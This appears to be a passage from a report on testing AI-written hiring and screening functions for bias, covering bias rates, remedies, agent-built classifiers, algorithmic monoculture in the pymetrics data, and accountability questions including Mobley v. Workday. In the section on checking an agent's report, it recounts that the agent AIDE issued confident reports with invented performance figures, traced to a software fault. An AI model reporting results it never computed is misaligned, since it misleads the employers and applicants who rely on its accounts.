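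The runs also need to use the same settings that the employer will use. One of these is temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. When Rabbi and colleagues lowered it from 1.0 to 0.2, the share of biased functions from Meta's CodeLlama rose from 28.5% to 65.2%, while the share from Google's codechat-bison fell from 40.1% to 19.4%. It is therefore hard to predict which setting is safer for a given model without testing it. The order of the facts in a request can also matter. For one Llama model, Sun and colleagues found bias in 50.4% of functions when the sensitive attributes came first in the list and in 43.7% when they came last.

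*From If-Statements to ML Pipelines* (2026) accounts for the effects of wording and attribute order by preparing 50 wordings of each request and shuffling the attributes. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) investigates whether a model's code also varies with the demographic characteristics of the developer. In case it does, it would be sensible to run the tests with the same accounts and standing instructions that staff will use to generate the real function.

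### How often models write biased functions

Huang and colleagues, as cited by Sun and colleagues, found biased behaviour in up to 49.10% of generated functions. This figure is still quoted, but it describes earlier models, and later studies have found rates from zero to 100% depending on the attribute.

Du and colleagues gave each model an unbiased example function and asked it to complete a similar one for hiring (540 occupations), university admission (320 subjects) or medical treatment (95 treatments). The functions could use sensitive facts such as sex, race, age or parents' income. Functions from all 11 models gave extra credit to university applicants whose parents held advanced degrees, and most models' functions favoured applicants from rich families, though GPT-4o's were more balanced. In hiring, most models' functions favoured younger candidates, and age bias was more common than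 bias by sex or race. Unexpectedly, functions from GPT models added points for women in male-dominated occupations, and the stated reason was diversity.

Each model gets a score, R + E − R × E, where R is the share of responses that leave out the sensitive attributes and E measures how evenly the remaining responses favour the different groups. For writing functions, the models scored between 0.63 and 0.93 out of 1. The score is useful for comparing models, but it can mislead an employer. A model that always uses sex, favouring men in half its functions and women in the other half, gets full marks for evenness, yet whichever function the employer uses will discriminate.

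*Measuring and Mitigating Bias* reports on a test of GPT-4o and Gemini that produced 100 functions for each setting. Sex affected 62% of GPT-4o's credit-risk functions when it had to use every available fact, and 21% when it could choose which facts to use. But even when it could choose, sex affected 78% of its functions for predicting income and 74% of those for predicting reoffending. Age affected 99% of the income functions and 82% of the reoffending ones. Race affected none of the income functions and 7% of the reoffending ones. Gemini's results were broadly similar. Age helps to predict income, so the 99% may partly reflect the task. Still, a tester who checked only for race would have passed almost all of GPT-4o's functions.

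Rabbi and colleagues tested models on 343 tasks, including university awards, staff development and social benefits. The share of functions that failed ranged from 28.3% for CodeLlama to 60.6% for GPT-3.5. For Claude 3 Haiku, 36.3% of functions failed overall. Only 4.3% depended on race, but 22.7% depended on employment status. Different models also favoured different races, which the researchers attribute to differences in training. An employer who changes the underlying model can't assume that the old test result still applies.

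Most of these models wrote their code directly. Many newer models reason first, and older ones will do so on request. Sun and colleagues compared the two modes in nine openly available models, using the tasks from Du and colleagues. Reasoning cut the average share of biased functions from 64% to 40%. In hiring it fell from 42% to 25%, and in medical treatment from 81% to 54%. The effect varied widely between models. Qwen3-32B dropped from 56% to 7%, while the smaller Qwen3-8B rose from 60% to 64%.

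Some of these functions may also have been less biased only because they did less, since a function with hardly any working rules contains few discriminatory ones. The average code-quality score, from a tool that checks for likely errors and breaches of coding standards, fell from 0.72 to 0.59. The three models whose bias fell most also lost the most quality. Llama2-13B went from 80% biased to 18%, and its quality score fell from 0.80 to 0.27.

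None of the studies that report rates lists a 2026 model among those it tested, so the percentages may be too high or too low for a current generator. The pattern across attributes is probably a better guide, since two independent teams found that models were more careful with race than with age, and one found the same for family background. A tester should list every attribute that the law or the employer protects and test each one.

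### Whether instructions and reviewers help

Employers will naturally want to ask the model to be fair. The results of doing so, and of some more elaborate remedies, differ widely:

| Change | Model | Biased functions before | Biased functions after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to reason step by step and ensure fairness | GPT-3.5 | 60.6% | 72.7% | Rabbi and colleagues |
| Telling the model that sex is a protected attribute (income task) | GPT-4o | 78% | 0% | *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* |
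| Three worked examples that explain which facts to avoid (age, income task) | GPT-4o | 99% | 6% | *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* |
| Separate agents that review and repair the code | GPT-3.5 | 48.4% | 16.9% | Rabbi and colleagues |
| Rewriting biased reasoning before the model writes code | Five open models | 56% | 9% | Sun and colleagues |
| The same method on 32 tasks from another benchmark | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 60.0% | 54.4% | Sun and colleagues |

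Telling a model in general terms to be fair does not reliably reduce bias. The instruction that made GPT-3.5 worse also made codechat-bison worse and had little effect on CodeLlama and Claude 3 Haiku. Du and colleagues tried a similar instruction on test cases about personality traits. For traits that people associate with women, it raised Llama 2's fairness score from 0.66 to 1.00 and lowered Llama 3's from 0.61 to 0.49. When Rabbi and colleagues divided the work among several agents and told each one to consider fairness, the share of biased functions rose from 24.5% to 31.1%. They suspect that no agent took corrective action because the responsibility was shared. Another possible explanation, which they raise for the single-model case, is that mentioning fairness brings demographic attributes into the model's working text.

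Naming the attribute works much better. In the GPT-4o study, it reduced the rate to zero for all nine combinations of attribute and task. This fits the grading experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which agents stopped favouring certain models once their instructions specified which columns to load. But a model can reach zero on a paired test by dropping the column, and its functions may still use proxies for the attribute. Other remedies had side effects. When the researchers asked GPT-4o which facts it needed before showing it the available ones, sex almost disappeared from the credit functions, but the share of reoffending functions that depended on race rose from 7% to 80%. After any fix, the tester has to repeat the paired tests for every attribute, including those that passed before.

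The reviewing agents sorted the facts into required and restricted before any code was written, then checked the result for up to three rounds. This nearly eliminated dependence on race, sex and religion, but dependence on employment status fell only from 22.2% to 16.6%. Rabbi and colleagues explain that the reviewer tended to accept employment status when it appeared beside income, because the two are correlated. The reviewer ran on the same model as the writer and made the same assumption. A person, or at least a different model, should check whatever an automated reviewer passes.

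The last two rows of the table cover a remedy that uses a small add-on to the model to detect biased reasoning and a second model to rewrite that reasoning. It cut bias by more than four-fifths on its developers' original benchmark, but by less than a tenth on tasks that involved public benefits, housing and unfamiliar attributes such as religion. A supplier's claim that it has "debiased" a generator therefore means little until someone tests the generator on the deployer's own tasks.

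### Comparing the procedure with an expert's

A function that rejects everyone passes every paired test, so the tester also needs to know whether the procedure works well, and for whom. To judge that, she needs something to compare it with.

The melanoma experiment by Richter and colleagues is the most careful comparison of this kind. They gave the agents AIDE and MLZero a training set of over 17,000 skin images with recorded skin tones, and renamed and shuffled its columns so that the agents could not rely on memorised solutions. The test set came from a different source and contained 656 images balanced between light and dark skin. A panel of three dermatologists had already classified those images, and the researchers also ran three programs written by human experts.

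They measured quality by AUC, the probability that a program gives a randomly chosen malignant lesion a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. They measured fairness by the gap between the AUC of the best-served and worst-served skin-tone groups. Each agent ran seven times under each of four instructions, making 28 runs per agent. The instructions grew more detailed, and the researchers read the resulting code to see what difference this made:

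| Instruction | AIDE's programs | MLZero's programs |
|---|---|---|
| The task alone | No fairness measurement or remedy | About half used skin tone as an input, with no remedy |
| Adds a request to be fair towards skin tone | No fairness measurement or remedy | Used skin tone as an input and rebalanced the diagnoses, regardless of skin tone |
| Adds that the AUC gap should be minimal without harming overall performance | 3 of 7 measured fairness and tried to improve it | Much as before, though two also reported results by group |
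| Adds a list of possible methods | All 7 measured fairness and applied a remedy | 2 of 7 gave more weight to under-represented skin tones |

More detailed instructions changed the code but did not make the results fairer. Every program from either agent scored at least ten AUC points below the dermatologists. The expert programs beat the agents' programs on both quality and fairness, and the agents' results varied far more from run to run. AIDE did better than MLZero on both measures and used about 6 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), compared with MLZero's 86 million. Even where a program gave extra weight to darker skin tones, its performance on the darkest group was often close to guessing, because increasing the penalty for errors on a group can't give a model the ability to tell that group's lesions apart.

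This may be partly because of how these agents search. They pick the winning program by its predictive performance, so a request for fairness can change how a program looks without changing which one they return. The expert programs, by contrast, chose among versions of their model by weighing overall AUC against the gap between groups. An employer that wants fairness to affect the agent's choice probably has to include it in the score that the search maximises.

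Richter and colleagues call the study exploratory. It covers one medical task and two agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini families with 20 search steps each. Newer models may write much better programs. With seven runs per instruction, a fault that affects a third of all programs could still fail to appear. The study shows that a program can contain visible fairness measures and still be unfair, which a tester who only read the code would have missed. It doesn't establish that agents are generally worse than experts.

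An employer can copy the design on a smaller scale. It can pay an analyst to build a simple scoring model from the same records, and have experienced recruiters judge a sample of applications. It should keep some recent applications out of the agent's reach, preferably from another site. It should also decide beforehand how it will choose among the functions that passed the earlier steps. Picking the best of 100 functions on the test data makes the winner look better than it is, because some of its lead will be due to luck.

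### The case for automating fairness

*FairAgent* offers a more hopeful view, that automation removes the need for deep expertise. Its system suggests which attributes are sensitive, and the user can accept or change its choice of fairness measure and remedy. The system then trains a model with that remedy and tunes it until the disparity between groups is close to a chosen limit.

The researchers tested it on census income data and on the records of about 27,000 law students, using five underlying models from different developers. They set a limit of 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.01. All 40 disparities they report fall between 0.04 and 0.06. Accuracy was mostly 82% to 85% on the income data and about 90% on the law data, but one combination reached only 72.5%.

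This result is compatible with the melanoma study because *FairAgent* applies established methods to tables of data and tunes directly to reduce the disparity, whereas AIDE and MLZero had to work out from an instruction what fairness required. For an employer, a system with a built-in fairness target seems safer than an open-ended agent that is simply asked to be fair. But the evaluation used familiar research datasets, with no outside test set and no independent expert's program for comparison, so it doesn't show how *FairAgent* would compare with a competent analyst.

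Meeting a fairness target also helps only if the target uses the right measure. One measure the researchers used is the difference between two groups' selection rates. If a firm selects 10% of one group and 5% of another, the difference is 0.05, which exactly meets a target of 0.05. But the impact ratio, which divides the lower rate by the higher, is 0.5, well below the 0.8 threshold for possible discrimination in US guidance. When a job has few places, a small difference in rates can mean that one group has half the other's chance of being selected. Somebody who understands the job still has to notice this, even when the design is automated.

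### Checking the agent's report

The invented performance figures that Richter and colleagues found in AIDE's reports came from an ordinary software fault. Many of the generated scripts kept their main instructions in a block that runs only when Python starts the file directly. AIDE launched the scripts differently, so Python skipped the block. The researchers had to repair the framework by hand before they could run the experiment. A non-technical user might have seen only a confident-sounding report.

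The tester copies the script and its data to a clean machine, deletes any saved predictions, and runs the script from the start. She then calculates the error rates herself from the decisions it produces, because a script can print error rates without computing them. If her rates differ from the reported ones by more than chance would explain, she should discard the report and find out why. She should also confirm that the file she ran is the one that will go into service. A pass applies only to that version, so she has to test the script again if the agent revises it.

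## Measuring the effect of one system screening for many employers

A screening system that passes every test before use will still turn away some people who could do the job. An applicant it wrongly rejects can apply elsewhere if only one employer uses it, but if the other employers use it too, they will all reject her. Testing the system by itself won't show how many of her applications depend on it.

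Algorithmic monoculture is a state in which many deciders rely on the same or similar procedures. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2021) points out that one automated system can replace thousands of human deciders, each with her own criteria, some good, some bad and some arbitrary. Suppose five hiring managers each have a different prejudice, so that one marks applicants down for career gaps, another for unfamiliar universities, and so on. An applicant with a career gap is marked down by one manager, but if all five adopt a system that penalises career gaps, she is marked down for all five jobs.

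In the two-job example, the function rejects 810 of the 1,500 applicants for Job 1, or 54%. If five employers each rejected 54% of applicants and decided independently, they would all reject the same person 4.6% of the time (0.54⁵), compared with 54% if they all applied the same function to the same facts. In both cases the average applicant gets 2.7 rejections from five applications, but the shared function concentrates the rejections on the same people. When every decider a person applies to rejects them, it is called systemic rejection.

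### The pymetrics study

This worry was theoretical for a long time because an employer's records don't show where else its applicants applied. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues instead obtained data from a vendor, pymetrics, on about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The agreement let pymetrics remove confidential information before publication but gave it no veto over the findings.

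Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics used game results to train a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role, whom the employer chose, from random profiles in pymetrics's database. The model therefore learned to recognise people who played like the chosen staff, and those people would not necessarily do the job well. It gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation.

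On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues count these applications as rejected, because a typical position drew about 2,400 applications and recruiters could not have read them all.

Two employers sometimes shared one model, which guaranteed an applicant the same score at both. The researchers found 42 such models, but few people applied to two employers that shared one. More often, different models used the same evidence. Twelve of the games were common to every position, and pymetrics stored each person's play and reused it for any further application within 330 days, so a poor result carried over to every pymetrics application the person made in that period.

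To find out whether the models agreed more than separate deciders would, the researchers compared two rates. The observed rate is the share of people with k applications who received no recommendation at all. The independence baseline is the rate to expect if each position kept its own rejection rate but decided without regard to the others. For one applicant, it is the product of the rejection rates at the positions she chose. With three positions that reject 40%, 50% and 60% of applicants, it is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12%. Averaging over all N people who made k applications gives

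baseline(k) = (1/N) × Σᵢ Πⱼ (1 − sⱼ),

where sⱼ is the selection rate of position j and the product runs over the positions to which person i applied.

The observed rate was above the baseline for every number of applications, by far more than chance would explain. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. As a rough comparison, if the decisions were independent and each had the average rejection rate, about 3% of people applying to four positions and one in 6,000 applying to ten would receive no recommendation.

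The figure for ten applications is less reliable than the one for four. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so 4% is about 21 people, whereas more than 35,000 applied to four. About 84% of applicants applied only once, so their results provide no evidence about repeated rejection. The researchers also counted positions rather than employers, so some repeat applicants may have applied several times to the same firm.

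### What the independence baseline can show

Bommasani and colleagues checked their baseline against an earlier experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies and recorded which ones called back. In that experiment the employers screened in their own ways, some with algorithms and some without. The researchers treated invented applicants with the same name and the same key characteristics as one person. A selection of the results shows how closely the two rates matched:

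| Applications | Invented applicants | Rejected by all, if decisions were independent | Rejected by all, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 375 | 1.6% | 1.9% |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. Bommasani and colleagues infer that the excess in the pymetrics data may be a distinctive feature of centralised screening.

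Real applicants differ in ability, which weakens that inference. Suppose five employers decide separately, and each rejects 90% of the weaker half of applicants and 18% of the other half. The overall rejection rate is still 54%, but about 30% of applicants would be rejected by all five, compared with a baseline of 4.6%. Good independent judges would agree about weak candidates too. The invented résumés could hardly produce this effect, because Kline and colleagues had designed them to be about equally appealing. The comparison therefore shows that pymetrics's models agreed with each other to an unusual degree, but not how much of the agreement came from sharing a vendor and how much from real differences between applicants. Separating the two would require a measure of how well each applicant would have done the job, which the researchers did not have.

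To test whether the rejected people had simply applied for the wrong jobs, the researchers asked pymetrics to score a random sample of applicants on every available model. This was possible because a model can be rerun on anyone's recorded gameplay. The results covered 939 people and 495 models, and each person was recommended by at least 52 models.

Nobody applies to 495 jobs, so the researchers also ran a more realistic version. They gave each person a wider set of models, which other applicants to the same jobs had also faced, and drew from it at random. Applicants needed 25 applications before the risk of systemic rejection fell below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. Getting an interview would take more applications, because a recommendation only put an application in front of a recruiter.

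The data also end in 2022, before employers could screen with current language models, and they don't record whom employers interviewed or hired. Results from games may differ from those of résumé screens. The 10% and 4% figures are good evidence that systemic rejection happens in practice, but poor estimates of how often it happens now.

### Adverse impact that pooled data hide

A vendor's overall figures can be misleading. In the two-job example, the system selects 50% of group A's applicants and 38% of group B's for Job 1, so group B's impact ratio is 0.76, below the 0.8 threshold in US guidance. If the vendor combines the two jobs, the totals are 1,000 of 2,000 applicants selected from group A (50%) and 480 of 1,000 from group B (48%), and the ratio rises to 0.96. Group B's better results in Job 2 hide the disparity that its applicants for Job 1 still face.

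Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported no racial differences large enough to draw scrutiny, using pooled results. Bommasani and colleagues got a similar answer when they pooled theirs. They then examined each position separately and counted it as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant:

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Ratio to the white rate | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
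|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Hispanic/Latino | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% | 0.8% |

About one position in ten had adverse impact on Black applicants, but those positions received a quarter of Black applicants' applications. If the system had recommended Black and Asian applicants to these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have advanced. Even grouping positions by broad occupation hid nearly all of the effect. Adverse impact by sex alone was rare, but 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women, so checking race and sex separately would have understated the problem.

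About 60% of applicants' records didn't include race, and the analysis left out any group with fewer than 30 identified applicants for a position. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect that they undercounted adverse impact. They also can't say whether a less discriminatory model would have served each employer equally well. This matters in US law because adverse impact can prompt an investigation but doesn't prove illegality.

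These disparities appeared even though the games included no questions about race and the vendor tried to remove bias from each model before release. The vendor now belongs to Harver, according to *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026).

### Different language models that make the same mistakes

An employer might try to avoid monoculture by choosing a language model that its competitors don't use. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different such models are. They compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random guessing among the wrong options. In a second collection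 of 349 models, where most questions had more options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

Models from the same company made more similar errors. Accurate models also made similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this pattern continues, employers that independently choose the best available model will screen applicants in increasingly similar ways.

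The researchers then had 20 models rate the fit between 60 résumés and 30 job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate hiring. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. If all the firms used one model, 75% would get none, since every firm would pick the same quarter. When each firm used a model chosen at random, about 20% still got none. Using a mix of models therefore excluded far fewer people than using one model, but far more than independent decisions would have. Kim and colleagues note that some of the 20% may have been poor fits for the job, in which case excluding them was reasonable.

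These were models from 2024 or earlier, but newer work suggests the same. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) had nine models judge applications for ten jobs, with fifty candidates for each. Eleven models wrote the applications, and some models both wrote and judged. All nine judges often rewarded or penalised the same features of style. A panel of models from different developers may therefore do little to correct the preference for machine-written résumés that Xu and colleagues found. But the judges differed substantially in how much bias they introduced, so the choice of model still matters.

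Models can agree without excluding anyone. In *You Are Rejected!* (2025), language models rated answers to hiring questions that other models had written, and no evaluator gave any candidate the lowest rating. GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat gave every candidate the highest rating. A screen that gives everyone the top rating excludes nobody, but it is useless for choosing between applicants. Measures of monoculture should therefore count how often different tools reject the same people, not just how often the tools agree.

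### Whether sharing leads to worse hiring

One complaint against monoculture is that employers as a whole end up with weaker staff. The best-known argument for this is a 2021 model by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, described in Hedden and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026). In the model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can use its own screening tool or a more accurate tool that both can share. The firms' own tools make independent errors. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that in some cases each firm does better with the shared tool whatever the other firm does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

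A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Of three candidates, only one is good. A firm's own tool ranks her first 50% of the time, second 30% and third 20%. The shared tool is slightly better, at 55%, 26% and 19%. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring her:

| | Other firm uses its own tool | Other firm uses the shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own tool | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Firm uses the shared tool | 44.5% | 40.5% |

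If both firms use the shared tool, for instance, the one that chooses first hires her 55% of the time and the one that chooses second hires her 26% of the time, an average of 40.5%. The shared tool has the higher figure in both columns, so each firm adopts it. One of them then hires her 81% of the time, compared with 82.5% if both had kept their own tools. When the shared tool misjudges her, the second firm repeats the mistake, whereas a separate tool would have assessed her independently.

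The loss is small here, and Hedden and Raghavan argue that it is usually modest. Later work shows that when firms are free to choose their tools, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one they reach. A firm gains by finding good candidates whom everyone else has overlooked, which gives firms a reason to look for them.

Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a shared tool could combine the estimates of separate tools. In their simulation, 1,000 candidates had true values that firms could estimate only with error. Separate tools produced better hiring than one ordinary shared tool, but a shared tool that averaged all the separate estimates did best. It also did best in a repeated version, where firms learned only about the people they had hired. As Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge, the practical difficulty is that somebody must first build all the separate tools. Nothing in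 the pymetrics data suggests that its models, which drew on one set of games, worked like this.

Another problem arises when employers choose whom to interview. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, model firms that all see the same score for each applicant and have limited interview slots. If every firm interviews the top scorers, the same few people get all the offers, each accepts one, and the other firms are left with vacancies. With very few slots, N firms that spread their interviews across different applicants hire close to N times as many people as N firms that all interview the top scorers.

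When firms spread out, an applicant can lose an interview to someone with a lower score. A firm may do best by interviewing the top tenth and the third tenth of applicants while skipping the second, where it expects too much competition. A firm can't tell from its own records how many rivals are interviewing the same person, so Baek and colleagues conclude that the platform would have to disclose the number. The complaint about quality therefore holds for a mediocre shared tool that employers follow mechanically, but it isn't an argument against sharing in general.

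### Whether it wrongs the people it rejects

In the full version of *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision isn't normally a moral concern in itself. If one manager dislikes an applicant's font, the applicant is unlucky, but other managers may not care. Creel and Hellman worry when the same arbitrary rule is applied everywhere, or when different algorithms are based on the same data, because a person can then lose access to a broad range of opportunities for no good reason. Hedden and Raghavan report that Creel and Hellman even propose making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a whole hiring or lending sector.

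In later work, Creel bases the complaint on what people could reasonably accept. People shut out by a shared screen could reasonably object to it if a cheap and feasible alternative would shut out fewer people. She favours having individual firms add some randomness to their screens, so that different applicants get through at different firms.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared tool does not, in general, leave more people without work. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be jobless however employers choose. When employers share a ranking, the runner-up at one firm is the first choice of the next. Someone whom every tool ranks second can still end up with nothing if the rankings are separate and each tool has a different favourite. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that being screened in is worth much to an applicant who doesn't get the job, and they question whether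 fairness calls for a lottery among candidates who are not equally qualified.

Some applicants gain when employers share a screening tool. In a model by Peng and Garg, candidates who score well on a shared tool receive offers from every firm, so everyone who gets a job gets their first choice. Similarly, in a simulation by Kim and colleagues, applicants who were hired got the best matches when all firms used one model. Sharing also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one when rankings were random, but about twice as likely when all firms used one model. This helps people who lack the time or money to apply everywhere. But the average match covers only applicants who found a job, so it leaves out the people the complaint is about.

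Hedden and Raghavan's point about numbers seems right, and it means the pymetrics results don't show that monoculture raises unemployment, though they are commonly read that way. But their argument assumes that firms rank everyone and work down the list until they have filled their posts. If a screen has a fixed cut-off instead, fewer people may reach a recruiter even if the number of jobs doesn't fall. And if interview slots are as scarce as in Baek and colleagues' model, fewer people may be hired too.

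Their reply is also weaker on second chances. One worry is that a strict monoculture would forward one firm's score to the next, so a rejected applicant could not improve her score. They call this a caricature, because any decent tool would respond to new qualifications and recent work. But pymetrics's arrangement came close to the caricature for up to 330 days. An applicant could complete a course or gain six months' experience in that time, and her stored game results would stay the same.

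So individuals still have a narrower complaint, that it is wrong to make one unreliable judgement about a person and use it in place of many while she believes that each employer has assessed her afresh. How serious this is depends on how often the judgement is mistaken, which nobody outside pymetrics has measured. She can learn something about which jobs to try from repeated rejections if the tool is accurate, but if it isn't, she may spend months applying to employers that all rely on the same mistaken judgement.

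### Who chooses the criteria

The complaint about concentrated power is the most robust of the three because it doesn't depend on the unemployment rate or the tool's accuracy. Each pymetrics client chose the employees its model would imitate. But pymetrics decided which traits the games would measure, what the comparison group would be, and how long a result would last, and those choices applied at 156 employers. An applicant who thought a game about risk-taking was a poor test for warehouse work would have had to persuade pymetrics, with which she had no relationship. According to Infobae's *Herramientas de IA para contrataciones pueden generar sesgos raciales y rechazo sistemático* (2026), Creel told the Financial Times that when one vendor dominates, its quirks can spread through a whole sector in a way that wasn't possible before.

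Pymetrics was not an unusually large vendor. According to May 2023 figures cited by Bommasani and colleagues, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used algorithms from HireVue, another assessment company.

Hedden and Raghavan point out that concentration has an advantage for accountability. When many employers use one procedure, inspectors have only one thing to examine, and a single correction reaches every employer. What went wrong is much harder to identify when outcomes depend on dozens of tools and the order in which firms hire. But the adverse impact at pymetrics was not visible until the vendor gave outsiders the data, and it could have refused. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that legislators consider requiring such access.

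Anyone judging how far employers depend on one system should therefore start with the vendor. An employer can ask which other clients use the same model, which data and tests the models share, and how long the vendor keeps a score. Only the vendor, or a regulator with the power to demand its records, can follow applicants across employers and compare the observed rate of systemic rejection with the baseline. The vendor can also rerun stored applications through every client's model, as pymetrics did for the researchers. This would show how many employers' models would reject an applicant, including those of employers she had not yet applied to.

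## Deciding who must answer for a decision

When one vendor's procedure rejects an applicant at several employers, each party can plausibly refer her to another. The employer didn't write the procedure, the vendor didn't choose the employer's settings, and the developer of the underlying AI model may never have heard of either. Accountability in Bovens's sense requires an actor who is obliged to answer, so someone has to decide who that is, preferably before the first complaint.

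### Many hands

Many people contribute to the software an organisation builds, so when it does harm, there may be no single person who both caused the harm and was at fault. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), written well before learning algorithms were common in hiring, Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands, a phrase from political theory. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a machine that gave several cancer patients massive overdoses of radiation in the 1980s. Programming errors, weak testing and missing safety hardware all contributed.

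Nissenbaum identified three other obstacles to accountability. People treat bugs as a natural hazard of software, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of programs while disclaiming liability for them. An employer that uses an AI agent can run into all three. For instance, a bug led the agent AIDE to report invented performance figures, and "the algorithm rejected you" is a familiar way of blaming the computer.

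She wanted clear standards of care for people who build software, and strict liability for its producers, who would pay for harm even if nobody proved they were careless. She also separated liability, which is based on the victim's need for compensation, from accountability, which is based on what someone did. A firm can therefore pay for a mistake without explaining it, and the explanation can come from someone who doesn't pay.

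### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that with some machines nobody is at fault, which is a stronger claim than that many people may each be partly at fault. He started from the premise that a person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour. Some machines change their behaviour as they learn, in ways that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict even in principle, so blaming either of them would be unjust. He concluded that society has to give up such machines or accept that no one is responsible for some of what they do.

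Deborah Johnson disputes this in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), arguing that a gap would result from human choices, not from the technology's complexity, because people decide whether to release a machine that nobody can answer for. Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that responsibility takes several forms, so it can make sense to demand an answer even when blame would be out of place.

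In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci instead divide the problem into four. To judge their categories, suppose the haulage firm's recruitment manager, who can't program, asks an agent for a function that screens drivers. The agent writes one that deducts points for a career gap. Neither she nor the agent's supplier asked for the deduction.

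| Gap | What is missing | In the haulage firm's case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | The manager didn't know about the deduction, but she could have had the function tested |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can give the affected person reasons | Nobody had a reason for the deduction, though the firm can say why it accepted the function |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain the decision to a public body | This would arise if a benefits agency used such a function |
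| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and can carry them out | The manager may not realise that she is a designer at all |

Matthias's argument applies poorly to this function. The manager couldn't have predicted what the agent would write, but the function stopped changing once the agent had finished. A paired test on career gaps would have revealed the deduction before any driver lost an interview. The firm had enough control while it could still reject the function. It would lose that control if it let the agent keep revising the function without new tests, but as Johnson would point out, that would also be the firm's decision.

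Matthias is more persuasive about faults that careful testing would miss, such as a proxy that nobody had reason to suspect. Perhaps no one deserves blame for such a fault, but the firm can still explain what happened, correct the decision and compensate the driver, since none of this requires anyone to be at fault. So the replies to Matthias show that someone can be required to answer for the decision, but not always that someone is to blame.

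The lack of active responsibility is probably the most serious problem here, and more philosophy won't fix it. Suppliers design these agents for people like the manager, who has never heard of a paired test. Telling her afterwards that she should have run one does little to help the drivers. The firm has to choose someone who can test the function to decide whether to accept it.

### Mobley v. Workday

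A US court is now considering who answers for a vendor's screening tools. Employers use Workday's software to receive and process job applications, and they can turn on AI features that score or rank applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 without getting any of them. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He alleges that the tools disadvantage applicants who are Black, over 40 or disabled.

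Federal discrimination law covers employers, employment agencies and "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that a software vendor is none of these. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 because it didn't support any of Mobley's theories about Workday's role, but she allowed him to rewrite it.

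In July 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on Mobley's amended complaint in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024). It held that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting candidates, whether the vendor performs that function with software or with staff who read résumés. The court had to assume at this stage that Mobley's factual claims were true, so it did not find that employers had in fact delegated anything to Workday.

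At the hearing, Lin had asked about a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically black college. Employers using the tool wouldn't know this, so they couldn't be guilty of intentional discrimination. If the law didn't cover the vendor, it seemed that nobody would be liable. "This is the very gap that the agency theory is intended to address," she wrote. This legal gap is similar to Matthias's, and Lin's answer resembles Johnson's in treating the gap as something people can close by deciding who must answer.

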